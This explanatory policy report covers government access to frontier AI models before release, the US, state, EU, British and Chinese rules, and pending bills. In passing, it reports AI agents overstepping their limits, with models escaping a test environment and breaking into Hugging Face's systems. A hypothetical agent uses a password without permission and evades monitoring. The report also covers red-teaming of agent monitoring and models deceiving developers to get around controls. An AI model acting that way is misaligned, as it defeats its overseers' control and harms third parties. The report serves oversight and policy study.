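# Government visibility into frontier AI projects before release: effects on safety and competition

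## What does it mean for a government to see an AI project before release?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached, and only a few companies (called developers, or labs) can afford to train one. Early visibility is any knowledge of such a model, or access to it, that a government has before the public can use it. This is now ordinary practice in the United States. By May 2026, Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had all agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examine models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Supporters of early visibility think officials need the time to find dangers and prepare for them. Critics think it exposes trade secrets, delays releases, favors the largest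 firms and gives officials influence they may misuse. Much of the dispute depends on details that the word "visibility" doesn't specify, such as when officials look, how much they see, which officials they are and what they may do afterwards.

### The stages of a project

A project begins with computing power. The developer buys or rents chips and finds data centres with enough electricity to run them. Outsiders can learn a fair amount about the developer's capacity at this point, because chip makers, cloud companies and utilities all deal with it. But they cannot easily tell whether a building full of chips is serving existing customers or training a new model.

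The main training run comes next and takes weeks or months. The model learns to predict text, and often images and code, from an enormous body of data. The developer's researchers watch the error rate fall and save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. They can only forecast what the finished model will do, and a checkpoint from early in the run can be a poor guide because it has not yet had the training that makes a model follow instructions.

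In further training, developers reward the model for solving problems (reinforcement learning) and teach it to refuse harmful requests. Many of the abilities that worry governments become measurable around this stage. Normally only the developer knows how this stage is going, but OpenAI chose to publish some details about its model Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some of the model's training for two weeks after a security incident, held back larger reinforcement-learning runs for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August. The larger runs were for future versions of Astra, while the first version was still awaiting release, so a model about to be released may already have a successor in training.

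Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, before or without release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes why it differs from a product launch. Staff may use versions that comply with any request, and the model may have permissions that no outside customer would get, such as reading the company's private code or starting training runs. Internal use also generates none of the complaints, press coverage and researchers' analyses that a public product does. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, warns that economic and strategic incentives may lead to more systems that companies use only internally. A duty to show a model to the government "before release" might never apply to those systems.

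In a limited release, the developer gives the model to chosen partners, usually to strengthen their defences, and the partners learn what it can do by using it. This stage can be short. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI offered Astra first to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying customers "in the coming days". Other limited releases last longer. In June 2026 Anthropic extended Claude Mythos Preview, which is strong at finding software flaws, to roughly 150 more organisations but still kept it from the general public, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026).

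Once a model is publicly released, anyone can use it, and customers, rival labs and criminals all start learning about it on the same day. A developer can still withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model because anyone can download the parameters.

### Five grades of visibility

The least a developer can give the government is notification that a model exists or is in training, without access to it. Officials learn who is training it and perhaps also how much computing power the run will use and a planned date. That is enough to arrange for testers or request more information, but officials can only guess what the model can do from its size.

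Written safety reports add the developer's own account. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts their possible contents into four subjects (training data, the set-up in which the model will run, internal test results, and safeguards) and three levels of detail. For internal tests, the least detailed level is an assertion without evidence, such as OpenAI's assurance to the evaluation group METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. The most detailed level is full test reports and transcripts of attempts to make the model misbehave. Even then, the reader depends on the developer's choice of tests. A lab that reports only results with the safeguards switched on can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if somebody bypassed them.

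Officials who can query the model depend less on the developer, because they can test a claim instead of only reading it. They send the model questions and tasks and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Charnock and colleagues call this black-box access and describe several limits. Testers cannot cover every possible input, the results depend on their skill at eliciting the model's abilities, and black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers). A refusal is also ambiguous, because the model may be unable to do the task or may be able to do it but trained to decline.

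Access to a version with reduced safeguards removes most of that ambiguity. The developer either switches off the model's filters or supplies a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse. CAISI says developers frequently hand over models in this condition, according to The Standard's *Microsoft, xAI and Google will share AI models with US gov't*. Testers can then better estimate what the model could do for someone who defeated its safeguards. They also need the ordinary version to learn how hard those safeguards are to defeat.

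The labels for these arrangements are not settled. Charnock and colleagues count a helpful-only model as a kind of black-box access, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts it in a separate "outside-the-box" group, along with source code and training data. "Black-box access" in an agreement could therefore mean different things. With deeper technical access, testers can retrain the model or inspect its internal calculations, which makes the estimates more accurate but exposes more of the developer's design.

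All such access is less useful when it is brief. According to Charnock and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

Finally, evaluators can work inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving them roughly an employee's access to internal systems, staff and documents. Unlike the other grades of access, which concern the model, this one extends to what the company does with it, for instance whether its monitoring detects when an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) exceeds its permissions. There are few examples so far. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part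 of Anthropic's agent monitoring and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. The investigators at OpenAI could not query the model involved, so evaluators inside a company may lack access that outside testers normally have.

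Neither visit was a government inspection. Officials learn of embedded evaluators' findings only if the terms provide for it, and Charnock and colleagues propose escalating to a government body only particularly serious or unresolved concerns that other mechanisms have failed to address.

### Knowing, advising and forbidding

Seeing an AI project before release does not determine what officials may do with what they learn. Suppose an official learns that a model can write working cyberattacks. If she can only advise, she can tell the developer to fix the model or warn a hospital to update its software, but the developer is free to ignore her. Alternatively, the law may let her delay or forbid the release.

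A scheme that lets a government see an AI model before release may not give it the power to block that release. Executive Order 14409, the American order of June 2026 on frontier models, invites developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before their trusted partners get it. The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rules out reading that section as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. But a government can also have powers outside such a scheme. The same administration made Anthropic suspend access to a frontier model, Fable 5, three days after its release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions the suspension as a contrast to the order's voluntary approach.

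A government can also have the power to inspect an AI project without knowing that the project exists. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill before the US Congress, would let regulators request a developer's code, data and model weights. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators would first have to know which companies to ask, and that they would have no hint of a system used only inside a company.

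It can be hard to tell whether a government is advising a lab or directing it. In July 2026, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models, while a White House official told the same reporters that it does not give approvals for releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Both accounts could be true, because a lab that sells to the government, or fears its next order, may treat a request as an instruction. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) had already asked in June whether officials might use the review period to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions.

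### Who receives the information

A testing institute such as CAISI or UK AISI measures models and usually has no power to punish developers, which makes it easier for them to share sensitive information with it. Its standing can be weak, however. CAISI, for example, has no permanent basis in law, as Tom's Hardware noted.

Because a regulator enforces rules, it can do more with a developer's report of a fault than a body that doesn't. But developers may well report less to a regulator, since their reports may be used as evidence against them.

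Intelligence agencies bring secure facilities and classified knowledge of how attacks work. Under the American order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. But the agency also spies on foreign systems, and a model that finds software flaws is both dangerous and useful for spying.

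A government may also be a customer. In spring 2026 the Pentagon reached agreements with seven AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, The Standard reported. Customers want a product that does what they ask, sometimes with fewer restrictions than its maker prefers. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. An official checking a model's safety before release has a different reason to see it than one negotiating its terms of use, even within the same government.

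In practice, it is hard to keep the recipients of this information separate. By October 2026, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to a news-site report that CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an account of the centre's staff being asked to report informally to a White House office. A lab that opens its model to a testing institute therefore cannot assume that the findings will stay there. It is also unclear which country's institute should test first. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British testers did.

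### A ten-month example

Suppose a lab runs a ten-month project. It secures its computing power in month 1 and does the main training run in months 2 to 4. It trains the model further in months 5 and 6, and its engineers start using the model for their own programming in month 6. Internal use and testing continue through months 7 and 8. Twenty operators of power grids and banks get the model at the start of month 9, and the public gets it in month 10.

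In month 6, the lab's security team discovers that the model, without its refusal training, can turn newly found software flaws into working attacks. In the same month, an internal agent uses a password without permission. The monitoring system misses this, and an engineer spots it by chance.

The table shows what officials would know if each arrangement had been in force from the start. Each row lists only what that grade adds to the rows above it.

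| Grade | Month 2: main training run | Month 6: further training, first internal use | Month 9: limited release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | A large run has begun, and who is running it | The main run is over; staff are using the model, if the duty to notify extends to internal use | The partners' names and the planned public date |
| Written safety reports | Which tests the lab intends to run | The lab's summary of its results, including the attacks if it reports them | A full report on the finished model and its safeguards |
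| Ability to query the model | Very little: the checkpoint barely follows instructions | The model refuses most requests for attacks | How the model behaves for partners |
| Version with safeguards reduced | Nothing more: there are no safeguards to remove yet | The model can build working attacks | How far its abilities exceed what the safeguards let through |
| Evaluators inside the company | Training plans, staff forecasts, the security around the model | The password incident, and why the monitoring missed it | Whether the lab fixed the monitoring, and what it is training next |

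In month 2, the more demanding kinds of model access reveal almost nothing, since there is hardly a model to test. In month 6, what officials conclude depends on their grade of access. Those who can only query the model might be reassured by its refusals, while those with the reduced-safeguards version would be alarmed. Neither group would learn about the password unless the lab told them. By month 9, officials learn something useful even from a bare notice, but twenty companies already have the model.

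These rows generously assume access from the first month. Under the American order's timetable, the access period would open no earlier than month 8, although the lab could consult the government before then about whether its model qualifies as covered. An official who learned of the attacks in month 6 could warn the lab, but in every row, whether she could stop the release in month 9 would depend on the law.

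### What each side claims

Supporters say early visibility gives officials and the operators of critical systems time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same model. They want safety claims to rest on evidence that others can verify rather than on what the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls "institutional faith". Some add that a voluntary scheme can achieve this without requiring government approval before release.

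Critics say that each additional body with access to an unreleased model is another way for secrets to leak, and that reviews delay launches that companies plan months ahead. They expect large labs to handle the burden more easily than small ones. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports the further complaint that secret review rules favour the big companies that have read them. Critics also doubt that voluntary reviews will stay voluntary, and fear that officials will use their early access as leverage for purposes that have little to do with safety.

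## What must developers show governments today, and what do they show voluntarily?

As of December 2026, no American statute requires developers to let a government test an unreleased model. Developers voluntarily show such models to CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA). California, the European Union and China impose binding duties on developers, and New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027, but most of these laws require documents rather than access to models. The federal government once had a compulsory scheme, which applied much earlier in a project than the current voluntary one does.

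### The federal reporting duty of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from every company developing, or intending to develop, a very large model. Each company had to report its training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), how it protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Owners of the largest computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and capacity.

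The duty applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Developers can do this calculation in advance, so a threshold in computing power can trigger a report before training begins.

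In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly and extended them to any qualifying training run a company planned for the next six months. The bureau never finished the rule, and President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The scheme would have given officials early notice and some test results, but not access to models or the power to stop them.

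### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in Executive Order 14409 resemble those in the rescinded order, but participation is now voluntary and models qualify differently. Section 3 of the new order, as published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the arrangements for unreleased models.

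Subsection (a) sets up the classified cyber test for covered frontier models. The NSA's director sets the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, others at the Pentagon. Agencies share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". Because the test is classified, a developer can't tell on its own whether its model qualifies, as it could with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The scope is also narrower, since a model that gave expert help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the definition.

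Under subsection (b)(i), a developer may ask the government whether a model "under development" qualifies. This is the only part of the section that covers development, and it sets no date for asking. A lab can ask after its main training run or a week before release, or it can choose not to ask.

Subsection (b)(ii) sets an access period of up to 30 days (an earlier draft had 90), so a lab that offers three days still meets the terms. The period ends when partners receive the model, so officials have more than 30 days before the public release if the partner stage is long. The clause doesn't specify what kind of access the government gets, so a lab could apparently satisfy it with the ordinary version of its model, which refuses dangerous requests.

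The same clause makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but leaves agencies and developers to decide what those are. Under Section 5, the order creates no right enforceable in court against the United States. A developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on its agreement with the agency or on trade-secret law.

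Subsection (b)(iii) provides for developers and officials to choose the trusted partners together, to promote secure innovation and strengthen critical infrastructure. Officials therefore have some influence over who gets the model, which goes beyond knowing what it can do. Section 2 separately directs CISA to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

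Subsection (c) is the clause against mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing requirement anyway, because the order invokes no statute that would support it and Congress has not passed a new one. However, the clause limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves any authority agencies already have under other laws.

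The order does not penalize developers that decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service says gaps could remain if major developers stay out, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that companies that take part may face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and red-team results.

The detailed terms were due on 1 August 2026. That week, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House to end confusion about the rules, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). The administration finalised the framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what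 outsiders could not tell, including which models it covers and whether it stops a developer from sharing a model with foreign governments. In his title, Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, so whether it amounts to licensing in practice is still disputed, despite the clause against licensing.

### The CAISI agreements and the White House accord

CAISI's agreements with five labs predate the order and are separate from it. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), access to major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not cover every frontier company. By May 2026, CAISI also had agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, but not with Meta.

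Access under those first two agreements depends on whether a model is major and new, not on its score on a classified cyber test. The order gives the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, only a consulting role. A lab with a strong new model may therefore deal with two sets of federal officials on different terms, and may have a third set as customers. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

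The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Its signatories were the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The document is a single page, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it. The companies promise four layers of control, which Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) sets out:

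1. controls during training and deployment that track cyber, biological and chemical dangers and keep models from entering systems they should not;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. outside auditors who check them independently;
4. an independent committee of the board that reads the audit reports and enforces repairs.

None of the four layers includes a report to the government. The accord covers training, which the executive order barely addresses, but auditors report their findings to the company's own directors. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". It may still have some legal effect in time. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

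The government can also obtain information by investigating. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has opened an inquiry into several leading AI companies, and Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents. Such an inquiry needs no special AI law, but it usually begins after something has gone wrong.

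### California

California is the only American state with a frontier AI law already in force. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

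Developers must publish much of what the law requires them to disclose. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, what it does about the results and how it secures unreleased weights. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The developer must also publish a transparency report, including summaries of its risk assessments, before or when it deploys a new model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this with the EU's law, under which developers make comparable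 disclosures directly to regulators.

The transparency report is due when a developer "deploys" a model, which covers making the model available to any third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Giving a model to twenty banks and power companies for their own defences would seem to count. The report would then be due by that limited release, though the developer could publish it the same day.

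Developers have two duties to the state itself, and neither depends on a release. Under the more unusual one, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary every three months of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The developer may set a different reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. This is the only American duty now in force through which a government would learn about a model that a company never intends to sell. However, the summary covers the company's own work, and the law does not prescribe the tests. The developer chooses them in its framework and is liable if it doesn't follow that framework.

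The other duty is to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow because most incidents count only if they cause actual harm. Theft of the weights or loss of control must cause death or injury, and other harm must result from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The exception, which requires no actual harm, is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

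Most AI incidents so far would probably fall outside a reporting duty limited to catastrophic harm. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the incidents labs have recently disclosed involved no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company's duty to report under SB 53 would have depended on whether the models had deceived OpenAI and how much that deception raised the catastrophic risk.

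The law exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests, and only staff who need to know may read the summaries. State officials may pass incident reports on to the legislature, the governor or the federal government after weighing trade secrets and security. The clause that allows this doesn't mention the internal-use summaries.

Governments can also learn about risks from employees. A developer may not stop staff who handle safety risks from reporting a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general or a federal authority, or punish them for doing so. Without such reports, officials would know only what the company chose to assess and write down.

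A large developer that breaks the rules risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty does not apply to smaller frontier developers, although they must also report incidents. The rules do not let California test a model or delay its release.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's SB 53. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 after complaining that the original bill imposed broad obligations without enough detail, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* compares the two laws. Both use thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, and both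 require published frameworks and quarterly summaries on internal use. But New York requires incident reports within 72 hours instead of 15 days, has penalties that rise to $3 million for repeat violations, and doesn't protect whistleblowers.

In New York, developers report to the Department of Financial Services, an established regulator that can write further rules. The department may share incident reports and summaries of risk assessments with other government bodies. Developers need its agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months.

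Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and pay a share of the cost of running the scheme. The statement lists only the company's contact details and owners, so officials do not learn from it what the company is training. Developers renew it every two years or when those details change. The department can require additional information, so the statement could become more useful. A company that fails to file or pay faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

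Illinois passed the third state law, SB 315, in July 2026. Its main addition is that developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. Like those laws, SB 315 requires reports of significant safety incidents, and it creates confidential channels for employees' concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The disclosure and whistleblower rules start on 1 January 2027, and the framework requirement and audits start a year later.

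Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have set a de facto national standard, since frontier developers operate in all of them. The federal government could weaken that standard. A December 2025 presidential order contemplated lawsuits against states over their AI laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### The European Union

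The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the earliest binding trigger of any of these laws. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The cluster in the earlier example would reach that threshold in three days. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition or after "it becomes known that it will be met". According to the Act's preamble, providers can know before training ends whether a model will meet the condition, because they have to plan their use of computing power in advance.

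The notice must include evidence that the model has met the condition, which in practice is an estimate of computing power. The provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the provider sends no notice, the Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative.

The Commission's AI Office receives more substantial information later. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents to the office. The Code of Practice of July 2025 gives companies one way to show that they comply. Companies that sign it promise to send the AI Office a Model Report describing the model, the risks they found, their safeguards and their reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable. The report is due by the time the model goes on the EU market, but a company acting in good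 faith may send an interim version by then and the full one within 15 business days, when the public may already have the model. Signing is optional, and Meta refused in 2025, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act by other means.

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, either through an API or with deeper access, including to the source code. It can also restrict a model's sale, order its withdrawal, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

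The Commission's powers under the EU AI Act are strongest once a model is on the European market. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before that point, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to notify the Commission during training. The preamble also excludes models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. The Commission may therefore know that a large model exists months before release but have weak grounds to inspect it until the company sells it.

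### Britain and China

Britain has no statute on frontier models. UK AISI tests them by agreement with each developer and cannot compel a company to hand one over, extend the testing period or act on the results. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading labs and several governments endorsed testing before release, but each company still decides when to give access. If the American framework restricts sharing with foreign governments, Britain would have no legal means of requiring developers to give it access.

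China has binding rules that apply just before a launch. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The accompanying technical standard lists 31 risks, including political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy, and companies are expected to keep at least 2,000 questions for testing their models' answers. Officials mainly learn what a model tells the public, as the process gives much less prominence to abilities such as writing cyberattacks.

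In practice, a Chinese company cannot launch such a service until the regulator has reviewed and accepted its filing. The measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a lab could deploy a powerful model internally for a year without being subject to them.

### Which rules reach development

In the ten-month project described earlier, if the lab planned to sell the model in Europe, the European Commission would be the first to hear of it, around the start of the main training run in month 2. The Commission would also learn the model's approximate size. By then, New York's regulator would have the company's address and the names of its owners.

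Neither discovery in month 6, the working attacks or the misused password, would automatically trigger a report. If the lab had assessed the catastrophic risk of using the model internally, California would receive a summary within about three months, which might mention the attacks. The password incident would count as a critical safety incident only if the agent had deceived the lab in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk.

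Most of the other arrangements take effect in the last two or three months. American officials could get access under the order in month 8, and CAISI or UK AISI could get it whenever their agreements allowed. The Californian transparency report would be due in month 9, when the twenty partners received the model. The European Model Report would be due in month 10, or in month 9 if the lab had already put the model on the EU market. If the lab wanted to launch in China, it would also have to file there before the public launch.

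The duties that apply early in development give officials only short documents. Officials get access to the model itself late, and mostly because developers agree to it. Only the rescinded American order required a developer to report both its training plans and its test results to a national government, and it still left the testing to the company.

### Bills before Congress

Several proposals would make federal visibility mandatory, though none is law. The most direct is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to give it information about training, safety tests and deployment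 plans. The review would cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and would last 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension.

The bill would also let the government block a model's release, not just review the model. A developer could generally deploy its model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

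According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments, and would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that his co-author, Lori Trahan, is reworking the bill and may proceed without him. Her version would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors with little human involvement. Much of that work happens inside companies, so a rule tied to release would miss it.

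*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators had discussed combining an override of state AI laws with a duty of care for AI firms and a federal power to block unsafe models. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts, developers would have to report major incidents to the Commerce Department under that draft, and registered outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists. Only the department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The draft would also override some state laws, so a federal scheme could give the national government more information but California less.

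Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but Trump, who has resisted measures that might hinder the AI industry, remains president. AP expects new rules to be hard to pass, and the law firm Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### The rules side by side

| Rule and status in December 2026 | Who | Trigger | What the developer provides | When | To whom | Penalty |
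|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409, section 3 (voluntary) | Developers that choose to join | A model above the NSA's classified cyber threshold | Access to the model | For up to 30 days before partners get it | Federal agencies | None |
| CAISI agreements (voluntary) | Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic | A major new model | Access, often with reduced safeguards | Before release | CAISI | None |
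| White House accord (voluntary) | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia | Training and deployment | Internal and external audit reports | No fixed date | A committee of the company's own board | None |
| California SB 53: internal use (in force) | Large frontier developers | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | A summary of the assessment | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation |
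| California SB 53: deployment (in force) | Frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | Making a new model available to third parties | A transparency report | Before or at deployment | The public | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| California SB 53: incidents (in force) | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | An incident report | Within 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
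| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Mainly large frontier developers | Developing or operating a model; internal use; incidents | Ownership statement; risk summaries; incident reports | Before development; every three months; within 72 hours, or 24 if there is imminent danger | Department of Financial Services | $1,000 a day for a missing statement; otherwise up to $1 million, then $3 million |
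| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027; audits from 2028) | Frontier developers; audits for large ones | Safety incidents; yearly audit | Incident reports; evidence of compliance | After an incident; every year | State authorities; an independent auditor | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 (in force) | Providers of general-purpose models | More than 10^25 training operations | Notice, with supporting information | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold or knowing that the model will | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
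| EU Code of Practice (voluntary to sign) | Signatories | Placing a model with systemic risk on the EU market | A Model Report | By the market date, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | AI Office | None of its own; the Act's fines apply to breaches of the Act |
| UK testing (voluntary) | Developers that agree | Each agreement's terms | Access to the model | As agreed | UK AISI | None |
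| China's Interim Measures (in force) | Providers of public services that could shape opinion | Public launch | A security assessment and a filing | Before launch | Cyberspace Administration | Orders to correct or suspend the service; penalties under other laws |

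## What does a government gain by seeing a model early, and how early is early enough?

Supporters of early visibility still use the arguments in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024). Kolt and colleagues wanted developers to tell governments about current and upcoming training runs, test results, accidents and near misses. They thought this would make people more aware of the risks, push labs towards safer practices and help policymakers respond to dangers that governments are best placed to handle. In one of their examples, a lab reports that a model has new cyber or biological capabilities, and national security experts in government then propose further tests or controls.

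In this example, seeing the model early helps only if the model is dangerous, somebody notices, somebody acts before the harm occurs, and the action works.

### A rough sum

The expected benefit of looking at a model early can therefore be written as a product:

*chance that the model is dangerous × chance that a test shows it × chance that someone acts in time × harm that the action avoids*

Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The numbers below are invented, but they show how the sum behaves.

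| Case | Model is dangerous | Test shows it | Someone acts in time | Harm avoided | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four factors are reasonable | 10% | 60% | 50% | $10 billion | $300 million |
| The test is poor | 10% | 5% | 50% | $10 billion | $25 million |
| Hardly anyone acts | 10% | 60% | 2% | $10 billion | $12 million |
| A rival has already released a similar model | 10% | 60% | 50% | $0.2 billion | $6 million |

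If any one factor is near zero, seeing a model early is worth almost nothing, however good the other factors are. Improving those other factors also adds little. Raising the test's success rate from 60 to 90 per cent adds $150 million in the top row, but only $6 million in the case where hardly anyone acts.

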